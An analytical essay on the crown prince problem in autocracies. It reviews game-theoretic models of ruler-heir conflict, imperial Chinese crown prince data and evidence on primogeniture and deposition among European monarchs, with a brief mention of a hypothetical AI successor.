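# The crown prince problem and whether an AI successor solves it

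## Why a ruler fears his heir and also fears having none

The crown prince problem is the danger that an autocrat's chosen heir will remove him early, because being named heir gives that person both a motive and the means. An autocrat is someone who holds supreme power without having to win it in a fair election, whether as a king, military dictator or party leader. If he names no heir, his supporters cannot agree on who comes next and may start to fight or change sides while he is still alive, which political scientists call the coordination problem. An autocrat who tries to avoid one of these dangers tends to create the other, and scholars have written about this dilemma since the early 1950s.

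### The ruler, the elite and promises that nobody enforces

An autocrat needs other people to command his troops and run his ministries. Here, "the elite" means the generals, officials, party leaders and relatives whose cooperation the ruler needs and who could remove him. In *Delivering Stability*, a study of European monarchs, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) trace this dependence to the size of the state. Once a state is too large for the ruler's household staff to manage, he has to share power, and the people he shares it with gain the means to depose him. He keeps them loyal mostly by giving them money, land, offices or influence.

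A coup is a seizure of power by such insiders, as opposed to a revolt from below. Coups are a common way for autocrats to lose office. Kokkonen and Sundell cite figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik for 1946 to 2008. Most exits from office in authoritarian regimes in that period broke the regime's own constitutional rules, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those irregular exits. Insiders therefore brought about more than a third of all exits, counting those that followed the rules.

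The bargain between ruler and elite is fragile because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but an autocrat appoints the judges and commands the police, so a general who was promised a ministry has nowhere to appeal if it goes to someone else. Promises about the succession are even weaker, because the ruler will be dead when they have to be kept. His heir may swear to keep the old supporters in their posts, but nothing compels him to do so once he commands the police himself. Some regimes have partial substitutes for a court, such as a ruling party with settled procedures or a council whose members can act together when the ruler cheats one of them. Where these are missing, insiders fall back on force and on guesses about who will have it. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, places all of authoritarian politics "in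 the shadow of betrayal and violence."

### The danger of naming nobody

An ageing ruler with no heir may have generals who are loyal because he pays them. They know the payments will stop when he dies unless the next ruler continues them. Most of them do not want a fight over the throne. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, argues that regime insiders will usually prefer the status they have to a gamble on supreme power. Kokkonen and Sundell give two reasons: a contender cannot be sure of winning, and the winner will probably get rid of his competitors.

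So the members of the elite share an interest in a quiet handover, but they cannot arrange one. They would have to agree on a successor, and without a lead from the ruler they have no obvious candidate. Discussing it is also risky, because a conversation among generals about what happens after the ruler's death sounds very much like a conspiracy. Each of them can foresee the struggle and expects the others to prepare for it, which is reason enough to prepare himself.

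At this point a coup can attract even someone who would have been content with the old arrangement. Kokkonen and Sundell point out that the leader of a successful coup is likely to become a focal point, the candidate people support because they expect everyone else to do the same. Striking first can therefore settle who succeeds. They also quote Montesquieu, who observed in the eighteenth century that contenders in an unsettled succession expect prison or death if they fail, and so have "a far greater incentive to ambition" than they would under a clear line of inheritance.

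Succession thus causes trouble while the ruler is still alive. In the early 1960s, Rush made this central to his account of dictatorship in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*. He described a cycle in which stable personal rule gives way to a succession crisis, which ends in either a new settlement or the break-up of the system. He held that the expectation of this crisis shapes the stable years before it.

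A ruler's death may be less dreadful than the anticipation of it. Marovic (2022), a leader of the student movement that helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, cites research finding that a dictator's death is the least likely cause of a dictatorship's end, since someone from the inner circle usually takes over. This is more comforting for the regime than for the ruler, whose safety while in office depends on what his generals expect to happen after his death.

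### The danger of naming someone

Naming an heir shows the elite whom to support and lets them hope for continued reward, but it also creates what the political scientist John Herz called the crown prince problem in a 1952 article, *The Problem of Successorship in Dictatorial Regimes*. As Kokkonen and Sundell report his argument, a designated heir has strong incentives to depose the ruler and take power at once. They also credit the article with the point that when there is no heir, insiders foresee a struggle over the succession and plan for it.

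The heir's motive is simple. He receives everything when the ruler dies, and someone else enjoys it until then. In *Autocratic Succession*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2004) reduces the contender's choice to doing nothing, in the hope of becoming autocrat some day, or forcing the incumbent out. How tempting the second option is depends on how long the wait looks, which is why a much younger heir, such as an eldest son, may be content to wait.

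Many people would like to be dictator, and most of them are harmless, but an heir's position gives him the means. In Marovic's account, an autocrat arbitrates among factions that distrust each other, and they accept his rulings because they have nobody else to ask. An heir is potentially a second arbiter. A faction that loses a dispute can support him in the hope that he will later reverse the decision, so the prospect of ruling already gives him a good deal of power.

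Zhou's *Last step to the throne* describes a trade-off in how much power a ruler lets his heir gather. More power makes for a smoother transfer when the ruler dies or steps down, but an heir with too much may claim the throne sooner than the ruler would like. An heir without soldiers or allies poses little threat to the ruler, but the elite has little reason to believe that he will survive long after the ruler dies.

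The heir also fears for himself, because the ruler who named him can name someone else. A former heir is in a worse position than a man nobody ever considered, because the next favourite will want to extinguish his claim. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015), in *Successor's Dillemma*, quote Lowell Dittmer, a scholar of Chinese politics, on this predicament. A favourite who depends entirely on his patron will fall when the patron does, so he eventually looks for a base of his own, and the patron is apt to see this as betrayal. An heir can therefore start building a faction without wanting to hurry the succession. To the ruler, preparing for self-defence looks much like preparing for a coup, and each man's precautions can alarm the other.

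The economist Gordon Tullock was an American vice consul in the Chinese city of Tientsin when the Communists took over the country. He came to think that economists and political scientists paid too little attention to undemocratic government, the usual kind in most places at most times. Tullock (1987) devotes a chapter of *Autocracy* to succession. In the passage that Li and colleagues quote, he supposes that a dictator normally hopes his country will keep running well after his death, but cares more about avoiding assassination. Formally naming a successor gives that person a strong motive for murder and also "reasonable security that he will get away with it."

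An heir who kills the ruler has less to fear from the next government than most assassins do, because he would lead it. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, Tullock thought people join an attempt to overthrow a government only when they expect a large benefit tied to their own participation, such as a job under the new one, and that this explained why high officials of the old regime lead most revolutions. An ordinary plotter may never be able to hand out the jobs he promises, but an heir expects to rule eventually anyway, so his promises are easier to believe.

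Li and colleagues cite Li Yuan, the first emperor of China's Tang dynasty, whose son Li Shimin ousted him. In 626 Li Shimin killed his elder brother, the crown prince, and took his place. About two months later their father abdicated and Li Shimin became emperor. He already had soldiers and a following, and the title of heir allowed him to take the throne without openly usurping it.

Mao Zedong, by contrast, destroyed the heir he had chosen. Li and colleagues connect his choice of Liu Shaoqi with the Soviet succession. Stalin had died without appointing an heir, and Khrushchev, who emerged as leader, soon attacked his record. Mao wanted his own programme to outlast him, but he turned on Liu during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969. Li and colleagues write that Liu "allegedly" sought a premature takeover. Their caution is sensible because a ruler who has destroyed his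 heir also controls the record of what the heir was planning.

### Why a selfish ruler might keep everyone guessing

A ruler may avoid naming a successor because he fears the heir. Taylor (2001), in the preliminary draft *The problem of succession*, offers another explanation. As long as several people can hope for the throne, the ruler can play them off against one another, and he loses that bargaining power once he chooses one.

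Taylor puts the choice into a small model. Let *s* be the share of all feasible candidates whom the ruler leaves eligible, so that *s* = 1 means that everyone may hope, while a very low *s* means that the field has shrunk to one. The ruler stays in power until time *T* and picks *s* at each moment to maximise

V = ∫₀ᵀ [δ₁U(s) + δ₂W(s)] dt + (1 − δ₁ − δ₂) Z(s(T))

U is the ruler's own benefit from power, which rises with *s* because more rivals give him more room to manoeuvre. W is the nation's welfare while he rules and Z is its welfare after he has gone. Both fall as *s* rises because an open succession creates uncertainty. The δ terms are weights for how much he cares about each. A purely selfish ruler (δ₁ = 1) keeps the succession completely open to the end. One who puts some weight on the country's future keeps it open while he rules and narrows it abruptly at the end. In this basic version,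 only a pure altruist (δ₁ = 0) settles on a single successor.

Adding assassination complicates Taylor's result. Striking people off the list creates disappointed pretenders who may turn to violence, so a longer list can protect the ruler as well as the candidates. But where assassination is common, the ruler may do best to keep the list short for most of his reign and widen it suddenly near the end, when easing the pressure from pretenders benefits him most. In another variant, the ruler can choose when his regime ends. If he cares at all about the future and has been shortening the list towards the end, he finishes with exactly one heir.

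Taylor's selfish ruler relies on habit instead of a law of succession. Taylor assumes that the longer a regime has lasted, the more likely it is to last another year, because people come to treat long possession of power as a right to it. Taylor illustrates this with Mexico between 1911 and 1940, where the average presidential term was three years. Under those conditions, a regime that had survived ten years would have had about a 90 percent chance of lasting an eleventh. This figure comes from fitting one number to one country's turnover, so it illustrates the assumption but doesn't test it.

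It is unclear how far Taylor's model explains real rulers. Its central result is close to its assumption that having more possible successors always gives the ruler more power. In the basic model, uncertainty about the succession harms the nation but never weakens the ruler's own hold on office. His generals do not desert him as he ages, whereas in the coordination problem they threaten to. The model therefore explains why a ruler benefits from not naming an heir but omits much of the harm that can result.

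Still, the prediction fits what most autocrats do. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), most authoritarian rulers today choose not to groom a successor because they fear the crown prince problem. Marovic cites the Russian sociologist Boris Kagarlitsky, who says Vladimir Putin has repeatedly promised to begin a transition but never done so, because once he nominates someone he is no longer fully in control. That remark would fit both Herz and Taylor. A ruler who says nothing about succession may fear his heir or may be enjoying the competition, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

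### What a solution has to do

A solution must convince the elite, while the old ruler lives, that a particular successor will take over and keep rewarding them, without giving anyone both a reason and a way to strike early. Keeping the successor's name secret or repeatedly changing it does not convince them. Kokkonen and Sundell note that European monarchs who could appoint their successors often delayed the choice or changed their minds, and that such doubt about the rightful heir sparked the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

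Keeping the ruler safe is somewhat easier than it sounds, because a coup needs both motive and means. A ruler can tolerate an heir who has an army but is happy to wait, or one who is impatient but has no followers. But the elite will only count on an heir who looks strong enough to hold power, and that strength would also let him seize it. The succession plan must also protect the ruler from people other than the heir, since a general or a brother who expects to lose from it may move against him before it takes effect.

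An AI successor is an AI system that will take over a ruler's authority, by his own arrangement, when he dies or becomes incapacitated. It appears to meet both demands, because it would not age and could keep the same bargain for decades, and because it might be built to have no desire for the throne and no allies in the army while it waits. No ruler is known to have named one, so the only way to examine the idea is to apply what political scientists have learned about human heirs.

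## When the heir strikes and when the ruler strikes first

An heir can serve loyally for years and then rebel without any change in his character. He is always weighing a coup now against inheriting the throne later, and his choice depends on his own strength, the ruler's health and the chance that the ruler will replace him. Congyi Zhou's *Last step to the throne* (online 2021, print 2023) models this choice as a game, which specifies who moves when, what each player can do and what each outcome is worth to him. Zhou looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither ruler nor heir could do better at any stage by changing only his own.

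### One round of the game

The game has two players, a ruler and the only candidate to succeed him. It runs in rounds, which work roughly like years, and each round has four stages:

1. If there is no heir, the ruler decides whether to name the candidate. Chance then decides whether the ruler dies, with a probability *p* that rises every year and eventually approaches certainty.
2. If the ruler lives and has an heir, the heir chooses how hard to build up his power, *S*. A modest effort brings a small and certain gain, while a strong effort may bring a larger one.
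3. Both men see how powerful the heir has become, and he decides whether to challenge the ruler by a palace coup or an open rebellion.
4. If the heir stays loyal, the ruler decides whether to keep him or strip him of the title.

*S* is the heir's strength relative to the ruler's and also his chance of winning a challenge. If the ruler dies naturally first, the heir takes the throne with probability *S* + *w*, where *w* is institutional protection, the law or custom that raises his chance. Neither probability can exceed 1. With *S* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.3, an heir has a 50% chance of winning a coup and an 80% chance of inheriting if the ruler dies naturally first. His power grows a little even when he makes no special effort, because members of the elite gather around the man they expect to rule next.

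The throne is worth *R* to the heir. He loses *b* if he fails in a challenge, is stripped of his title or cannot hold the throne after the ruler's death. The ruler receives a regular benefit for each year in power and loses *b* if the heir overthrows him. He also gets a bonus, a fraction of *R*, if the heir he named takes over peacefully when the ruler dies. This bonus represents the ruler's concern for his legacy, and he forfeits it if he dismisses the heir or never names one. Both men value future rewards less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, for instance, a reward due next year is worth 95 percent of the same reward today.

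### The point at which each man acts

A coup brings the heir *R* with probability *S* and costs him *b* otherwise, so on average

value of striking = S(R + b) − b

If he waits, the ruler may die next year and leave him the better odds of a peaceful succession. Otherwise he is still an heir, with everything that involves. Writing δ for the discount factor and V for the value of still being heir after the ruler survives another year,

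value of waiting = δ × {p × [(S + w)(R + b) − b] + (1 − p) × V}

Waiting gives the heir the benefit of *w*, but it delays the prize and exposes him to dismissal. As he grows stronger, the value of striking rises faster than the value of waiting, because he discounts a later prize and because his chance of inheriting cannot exceed 1. The level of power at which the two values are equal is his challenge threshold, and above it he rebels. If he faces no risk of dismissal, the threshold rises as the ruler's health declines, because he has less reason to fight for a prize that will soon be his anyway.

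A ruler can dismiss his heir and lose his legacy, or keep him for the chance of a legacy and risk a coup. A stronger heir is better able to hold the throne later, but also to seize it now. For a healthy ruler, the danger eventually outweighs the advantage as the heir grows stronger. The ruler's tolerance threshold is the level of the heir's power at which he would rather have no heir. Zhou finds that this threshold rises by a smaller amount each year, so the ruler lets the heir's power grow less and less.

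A ruler near death stops dismissing heirs because he has few years in power left to protect and the legacy benefit is close. If he is sure to die next year, dismissing the heir gives him only this year's benefit from ruling, while keeping the heir adds a good chance of a peaceful succession. There is therefore a date after which dismissal never benefits the ruler, and an heir who still has his title on that date is safe from him.

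### Fear and greed

Before that date, the heir's challenge threshold can never lie above the ruler's tolerance threshold. An heir whose power has just passed the ruler's threshold knows that he will be dismissed and lose *b* for certain. If he challenges, he loses *b* only if the challenge fails, so he challenges even when his chance of winning is poor.

According to Zhou, the two thresholds are the same in the early years of the relationship. The heir is still too weak to want a fight, so he challenges the ruler only out of fear of losing his position. Later his threshold can fall below the ruler's, and he then strikes out of greed, while the ruler would still have tolerated him.

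How fast the fearful heir builds power depends on how close he is to the ruler's limit. While he is weak, he builds it as fast as he can, because the ruler does not mind. Once a large gain could take him over the limit, he slows down and keeps a low profile. But if he gets so close that even the small gain he cannot avoid would probably take him over, caution no longer protects him, and he again gathers power as fast as he can to prepare for the fight.

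An example with fixed numbers makes the effect of fear easier to see. It is an illustration and not one of Zhou's results, and it simplifies the game by holding the heir's power and the ruler's health constant. It also replaces the ruler's threshold with a fixed chance, every year he survives, that he dismisses the heir. Let *S* = 0.5, *w* = 0.3, *p* = 0.1, *R* = 10 and *b* = 5, with a discount factor of 0.95. Striking is worth 0.5 × 15 − 5 = 2.5. Inheriting is worth 0.8 × 15 − 5 = 7, but the heir has to wait for it. If the yearly risk of dismissal is *d*, the value of waiting solves

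V = 0.95 × {0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × [(1 − d)V − 5d]}

The table gives the answers for three levels of risk, and for a much less patient heir who faces no risk at all.

| Discount factor | Yearly risk of dismissal | Value of waiting | Value of striking | Heir's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 4.6 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.4 | 2.5 | Strike |
| 0.95 | 20% | −0.6 | 2.5 | Strike |
| 0.80 | 0% | 2.0 | 2.5 | Strike |

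The patient heir rebels once the yearly risk of dismissal reaches roughly 4.7 percent, even though he is no stronger or greedier than before. A ruler who becomes slightly more suspicious can push him past that point, which gives the ruler better grounds for suspicion. The impatient heir in the last row strikes even under a ruler who would never have dismissed him, because he puts so little value on a throne he may not receive for ten years.

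In the example, an heir's loyalty depends on institutional protection and on how the ruler treats former heirs. Without protection (*w* = 0), waiting is worth only about 1.6 even if the ruler never dismisses anyone, so the patient heir strikes too. A ruler who is known to kill his former heirs also makes his current one more dangerous. If *w* were 0.3 again and a dismissed heir could retire unharmed, while a failed coup still cost him 5, he would accept a yearly dismissal risk of about 14 percent before rebelling, three times as much as in the original example.

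### From honeymoon to suspicion to transition

Under a long-lived ruler, these incentives produce three phases. In the honeymoon phase, the heir has just received the title and is too weak to threaten anyone, because the ruler timed the appointment that way. The chance of conflict is zero, and the heir uses the time to grow stronger. The phase of mutual suspicion begins when the ruler can no longer ignore the heir's strength. The heir tries to look harmless, but his power keeps slowly growing while the ruler tolerates less and less further growth, so keeping a low profile only postpones the problem. In the transition phase, the ruler is close to death and has no reason to dismiss the heir. The heir may still be tempted to seize power early, but the ruler is increasingly likely to die before the heir acts.

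Conflict is therefore most likely in the middle of the relationship. Zhou describes an heir who wants to avoid conflict as racing against time. If the ruler's health fails quickly, the honeymoon can lead straight into the transition. If it declines more slowly, the heir may stay inconspicuous until the danger has passed. If the ruler stays healthy long enough, the heir can no longer avoid conflict.

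China's Kangxi Emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, named his infant son Yinreng heir, deposed him in 1708, restored him the following year and deposed him for good in 1712. By the time Yinreng fell, according to The World of Chinese's *The Road to Succession* (2020), nine princes were competing for the throne. In a 1717 edict, the emperor complained that his officials were asking for an heir because they feared he might die suddenly. He told them he had spent ten years writing down his intentions and was keeping the document sealed.

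Zhou's basic game fits the three decades between Yinreng's appointment and his first dismissal fairly well. It doesn't fit Kangxi's last years, because an old ruler in the game should name an heir openly and then stop worrying about him. Kangxi had 24 sons who reached adulthood, so the dynasty would not lack a candidate, and he may have thought the open title did more harm than good. He also gave the title back to Yinreng after dismissing him, which the game rules out.

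### When to name an heir and how strong he should be

Naming an heir early gives him time to become dangerous, but a ruler who waits too long may die without an heir and leave chaos. Zhou shows that the best moment falls within a limited window, which comes later for a candidate who is already powerful or could gain power quickly. If a candidate were certain to win any coup, the ruler would name him only when close to death.

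Institutional protection usually reduces the risk of conflict. A higher *w* gives the heir a better reason to wait, so the ruler has less to fear from him and can name him sooner. But an early appointment also gives the heir more years to build up his power, and in some versions of the game this raises the risk again. If a law fixes the heir from the first day of the reign, the ruler can't choose when to name him. When that heir already has a following and the ruler is in good health, the two may clash at once, without a honeymoon period. This is one reason the age gap between ruler and heir matters.

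A second candidate makes the heir less secure. The ruler can now dismiss the heir and still have a successor, so he becomes less tolerant of the heir's growing power. A weak heir would otherwise be safe near the end of the reign, but an ageing ruler who cares about his legacy may now replace him with someone more likely to hold on to the throne.

A ruler cannot avoid all this by choosing a weak heir and keeping him weak, because an heir needs power to inherit. Li and colleagues calculate how much he needs using a different model, in which the heir builds a following from the ruler's own supporters. Let θ be the share he has won over. After the ruler dies, the heir has to defeat the supporters he hasn't won over, and he is sure to do so once θ reaches one half. While the ruler is alive, the heir needs more than that because the ruler has an advantage σ from being in office, so a rebellion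 succeeds only if θ is greater than (1 + σ)/2.

This leaves a range that a careful ruler could use. If σ is 0.2, for example, an heir with between 50 and 60 percent of the ruler's supporters is strong enough to inherit but too weak to rebel. But the heir wants to be at the top of the range, and he has to guess where that is. If he overestimates the ruler's advantage, he builds too large a following and the ruler has to act. By then the ruler can no longer win a contest among the elite, so he has to call on the public to help remove the heir. Li and colleagues conclude that a ruler who has no hope of winning such an appeal will not name an heir.

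They also looked for signs of this behaviour among 169 dictators who held office for more than ten years between 1875 and 2011. Heirs who had openly grabbed for power were less likely to take over. The heir's patience, which they measured by his age when appointed and the length of his wait, made no detectable difference. They suggest that rulers may pick patient men, which would hide the effect. The finding about aggressive heirs fits both models, but it is based on only about 60 heirs. It may also reflect the accusations that rulers make against heirs they remove, as with Liu Shaoqi.

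### The record of Chinese crown princes

Zhou compares the model with imperial China, where the title of crown prince makes heirs easy to identify. The data cover 180 crown princes, from the Han dynasty to the Qing. Emperors dismissed 27 of them, and either the same emperor or the next one executed 21 of those 27. These deaths justify a large value for *b* and help explain why an heir who expected dismissal might attempt a coup that was unlikely to succeed.

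Only five crown princes overthrew their emperor, so in this record the ruler struck first much more often than the heir. But the five include only successful coups, and a prince who rebelled and lost may be among the 27. The data also omit princes who, like Li Shimin, forced an emperor to give them the title. That makes sense in a study of heirs whom rulers chose, but it excludes some of the most determined sons.

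The best evidence for institutional protection comes from the status of the heir's mother. An emperor had many consorts but only one empress, and custom put her sons ahead of the other princes. Among crown princes, 8.7 percent of empresses' sons and 20.1 percent of the others were dismissed by the emperor or overthrew him. Emperors also named an empress's son sooner, after an average of 1.56 years compared with 3.56 years for other heirs. Both differences are in the direction the model predicts for a higher *w*.

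The lower conflict rate is based on four cases out of 46, and three more would have raised it to about 15 percent. The classification is also a problem, because a prince counts as an empress's son if his mother held that title when his time as heir ended. An emperor who had turned against his heir might demote the mother first, and the prince would then be counted with those whose mothers were not empresses. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore exist because conflict led to the mother's demotion, rather than because her title protected her son.

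Crown princes with more brothers were more likely to come into conflict with the emperor. This happened to 13.1 percent of those with no more than five brothers, 17.6 percent of those with six to ten, and 30 percent of those with more than ten. Zhou takes this as support for the claim that a ruler with substitutes is quicker to dismiss his heir. It may well be, but a long-lived emperor also had more opportunity both to father sons and to quarrel with one of them. The percentages are not adjusted for length of reign, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

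### What the game leaves out

In Zhou's model, the people whom the ruler did not choose have no moves, so they cannot attempt a coup or conspire to turn the ruler against his heir. This is a large omission for predicting whether an heir will reach the throne, because in the Chinese data people other than the emperor overthrew 22 crown princes, nearly as many as emperors dismissed.

The game also leaves out any help the heir gives while the ruler is alive. Its ruler wants an heir only for the sake of his legacy, so he can readily dismiss one when he is young and healthy. Real heirs command armies and run ministries, and having an heir may discourage other plotters. Wang (2018), using data on Chinese and European monarchs, estimates that having at least one son halved a ruler's risk of deposition at any given time, mainly because he could name the son as heir. The estimate depends on the assumption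 that, among rulers with children, having a son was a matter of chance. If the estimate is right, a ruler who dismisses his heir gives up some of his own safety, and he should tolerate a stronger heir than Zhou's ruler does.

A ruler who relies on a capable subordinate has a related problem even when he has promised the subordinate nothing. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model he is developing with two colleagues, in which a dictator's right-hand man works for him but can also try to replace him in a coup. An heir who does useful work is in much the same position, but also has a claim to the throne.

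Both players in Zhou's game know exactly how strong the heir is and how likely the ruler is to die. In practice, rulers hide their illnesses and heirs hide their allies. An heir who does not know that the ruler is dying may launch a coup a month before he would have inherited, while a ruler who overestimates his heir may remove a harmless one. The game also gives the ruler only two choices, to keep the heir or dismiss him. A real ruler can also post the heir to a distant province or give his regiments to someone else. This might hold the heir's power below the threshold for years, or it might convince him that he is about to be dismissed.

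Finally, the heir in the game never falls ill, though 22 of the Chinese crown princes died of natural causes before inheriting. *The Successor's Successor*, an article on Mao Zedong and his designated heir Lin Biao, describes how an heir's poor health can cause a conflict. Mao knew that Lin might not outlive him, so he treated the appointment as a stopgap and recommended Zhang Chunqiao to succeed Lin. Lin wanted his son, Lin Liguo, to succeed him instead. He promoted his son as a "super genius" and at least tolerated his building a private armed force inside the Chinese army. Lin may have been willing to wait for his own turn to rule, but he and Mao still disagreed about who should rule after him.

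## Which succession rules have made heirs safe

Mao chose his own heirs and could change his mind about them, as most Chinese emperors could. In much of medieval and early modern Europe, law or settled custom determined the heir, whatever the king thought of him. One such rule was primogeniture, under which the eldest child, historically the eldest son, inherits the throne. Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture gives the elite a known successor without giving the ruler an impatient rival.

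### Why an eldest son can afford to wait

Tullock argues that a young heir who attempts a coup and fails loses the many years he could have reigned after the ruler's death. In a line that Kokkonen and Sundell quote, he concludes that "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die." Brothers and generals are usually closer to the ruler's age, so they would have fewer years to reign if they waited.

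Suppose that everyone lives to 60, the king is 45, and his heir cares only about years on the throne and would lose only his inheritance if a plot failed. If the heir is the king's 42-year-old brother, he will reign for three years if he waits and 18 if he seizes the throne now, so he gains from any plot with more than a one-in-six chance of success. If the heir is instead the king's 20-year-old son, he will reign for 25 years if he waits and 40 if he seizes the throne now, so he needs a chance of more than 62.5 percent. The risk of execution would make both men more cautious, but the brother would still accept much worse odds than the son.

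When birth order decides the succession, the elite also know who the heir is. The generals do not have to guess whom the others will support, and no ambitious minister can hope to win the position for himself. Kokkonen and Sundell point out that old and sick rulers become less able to reward their supporters, so a young heir can reward the elite for longer.

All this works only if the king has a son and cannot disinherit him at will. Even then, an heir's willingness to wait does not restrain people who want him on the throne sooner. Elizabeth I of England, who had no children and refused to name a successor, worried more about her subjects than about any particular heir. As Jørgen Møller recounts on OUPblog, she told the Scottish ambassador that the English always dislike their present government and "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed." A young heir can refuse to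 lead such people, but he may find that harder as he grows older and his father still reigns.

### Election, appointment and succession by brothers

In many European monarchies around the year 1000, a small elite elected the king, usually from a single royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a description of the English system as one in which the family, rather than any individual, inherited the throne. Election avoided the crown prince problem because the king had no crown prince to fear, but it left the coordination problem largely unsolved because nobles could not know whom they would serve after his death.

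Appointment lets the ruler name anyone he likes. It became customary in some partly elective monarchies, and Peter the Great made it law in Russia. It solves the coordination problem only if the ruler chooses an heir and keeps to that choice. Montesquieu thought appointment made the Russian throne "as tottering as the succession is arbitrary." The ruler could at least choose a young heir, who would be more patient than a brother but less secure than an eldest son under primogeniture.

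The third common system was agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's next brother inherits before any of his sons. It was used mainly in Slavic countries, including early Poland and Kiev. When the last brother dies, the throne goes to the eldest brother's eldest surviving son, and then to that son's brothers and cousins in turn. The elite knows who is next, so there is normally no coordination problem. But the next man is often only a few years younger than the ruler, and others of similar age are waiting behind him. Most of them will reign only if somebody ahead of them dies early.

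Both election and seniority tended to produce adult kings who could lead an army, an advantage that matters little in Tullock's argument. Nobles had good reason to care about this, because a foreign conqueror might replace the whole elite, as happened in England after 1066. Under primogeniture, the king's eldest son inherits regardless of his age or ability to command.

### The fate of 961 European monarchs

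Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They identified each state's rule of succession from its law, or from custom where there was no law. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They did not count natural deaths, voluntary abdications or defeats by foreign enemies.

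| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Son succeeded | 56% | 25% | 22% |
| Brother succeeded | 10% | 10% | 24% |

The differences are large and in the direction Tullock expected. Successors under primogeniture were on average a generation younger than the monarchs they followed, while those under agnatic seniority were less than ten years younger. The table also shows that practice often departed from the ideal. Under agnatic seniority, a brother succeeded only about a quarter of monarchs, and someone other than a brother or son succeeded more than half.

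Percentages like these could make primogeniture look safe even if it did nothing, because it spread during centuries in which killing kings became rarer anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell cite figures from the criminologist Manuel Eisner, in which the murder rate for European rulers fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth.

To deal with this, they estimated each monarch's hazard, meaning the risk that his enemies would depose him at a given point in his reign if he had lasted that long. They compared each rule with election, allowing for a general trend over time. A hazard ratio of 0.25 means a quarter of the risk under election, and a ratio of 2 means twice the risk. They repeated every comparison using John Morby's *Dynasties of the World*, a reference work whose lists of depositions leave out nearly all murders and deaths in civil war.

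| Comparison with election | Primogeniture, own coding | Primogeniture, Morby | Seniority, own coding | Seniority, Morby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.98 | 5.32 |
| Adding parliament, religion, foreign threats and age of the state | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.38 (not significant) | 3.59 |
| Adding the fate of the previous monarch | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.27 (not significant) | 3.15 |
| Within the same state over time | 0.34 | 0.21 | 2.57 | 10.69 |

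Monarchs under primogeniture had a 75 percent lower risk than elected ones when the only control was the time trend, and a more than 60 percent lower risk with further controls. The bottom row is the hardest test because it uses only changes within a state, which excludes the effect of any permanent feature of a country that might affect its kings' safety. The risk under primogeniture was 66 percent lower than under election by Kokkonen and Sundell's own coding and 79 percent lower by Morby's.

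The difference in risk between monarchs with and without primogeniture remains when monarchs of the same state are compared, but the difference for parliaments more or less disappears. Across states, monarchs with a parliament had about half the risk of those without one, and many scholars have credited parliaments with making European kings safer.

### An heir of the ruler's own age

Tullock's argument implies that brothers are more dangerous than sons. Kokkonen and Sundell could not test this directly, because for many states nobody knows who all the possible heirs were or when they were born, so they looked at who took over. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four times as likely to have lost the throne to domestic enemies as monarchs succeeded by sons, or six times as likely under Morby's coding.

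Kokkonen and Sundell warn that they measured the successor's identity after the event. This is a serious limitation because if a king's brother murders him and takes the crown, the data record a brother as successor, whereas if the king dies in bed, his son probably inherits. Some of the fourfold difference may therefore reflect who wins coups rather than how dangerous it is to have a brother as heir. The data also don't show whether the man who took over was the expected heir.

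The comparison between seniority and election avoids this difficulty because it depends on the rule in force, not on who the successor is. Kokkonen and Sundell infer from it that the crown prince problem was a greater threat to monarchs than the coordination problem, and that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of similar age. Solving the coordination problem in the wrong way can therefore leave a ruler worse off than not solving it.

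The evidence on agnatic seniority is weaker than the evidence for primogeniture. Under the study's own coding, the difference between seniority and election is no longer statistically significant in comparisons across states once controls are added. It is significant within states, but the estimates range from 2.6 to 10.7 times the risk, depending on the coding. Agnatic seniority also gives a ruler several rivals at once, so the data cannot separate the effect of an heir's age from the effect of having many relatives in line for the throne. An autocrat who named a single brother and excluded everyone else might do better than these monarchs did.

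### Whether primogeniture made kings safe or safe kings adopted it

A king who dominates his nobles can more easily make them accept his son as heir. If such kings introduced primogeniture, the rule would appear to protect them even if it was their armies that kept them safe. Kokkonen and Sundell raise this objection and answer it by comparing monarchs within each of 12 states that changed their succession rule. In all but a few of these states, enemies deposed fewer monarchs while primogeniture was in force.

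This helps, but a king may still have become stronger and changed the law at about the same time. In Denmark, for example, Frederick III made the throne hereditary in 1660 and gained absolute power almost simultaneously, so it is hard to know how much of the later calm was due to the succession rule.

According to Kokkonen and Sundell, only Kurrild-Klitgaard had examined the question directly before them, and he found that Danish and Swedish monarchs were safer after primogeniture became law. His study of Denmark from about 935 to 1849 found fewer coups by contenders once succession was automatic and hereditary. Studying one country keeps many things constant, but much besides the succession law changed in Denmark over those nine centuries.

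Kokkonen and Sundell's classification of the rules may also slightly favour primogeniture. They counted a law only if a later succession followed it and the new monarch lasted at least a year. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes attempts at primogeniture that rivals defeated at the first succession. However, they applied the same condition to the other rules, and a separate analysis based on long-standing custom gave similar results.

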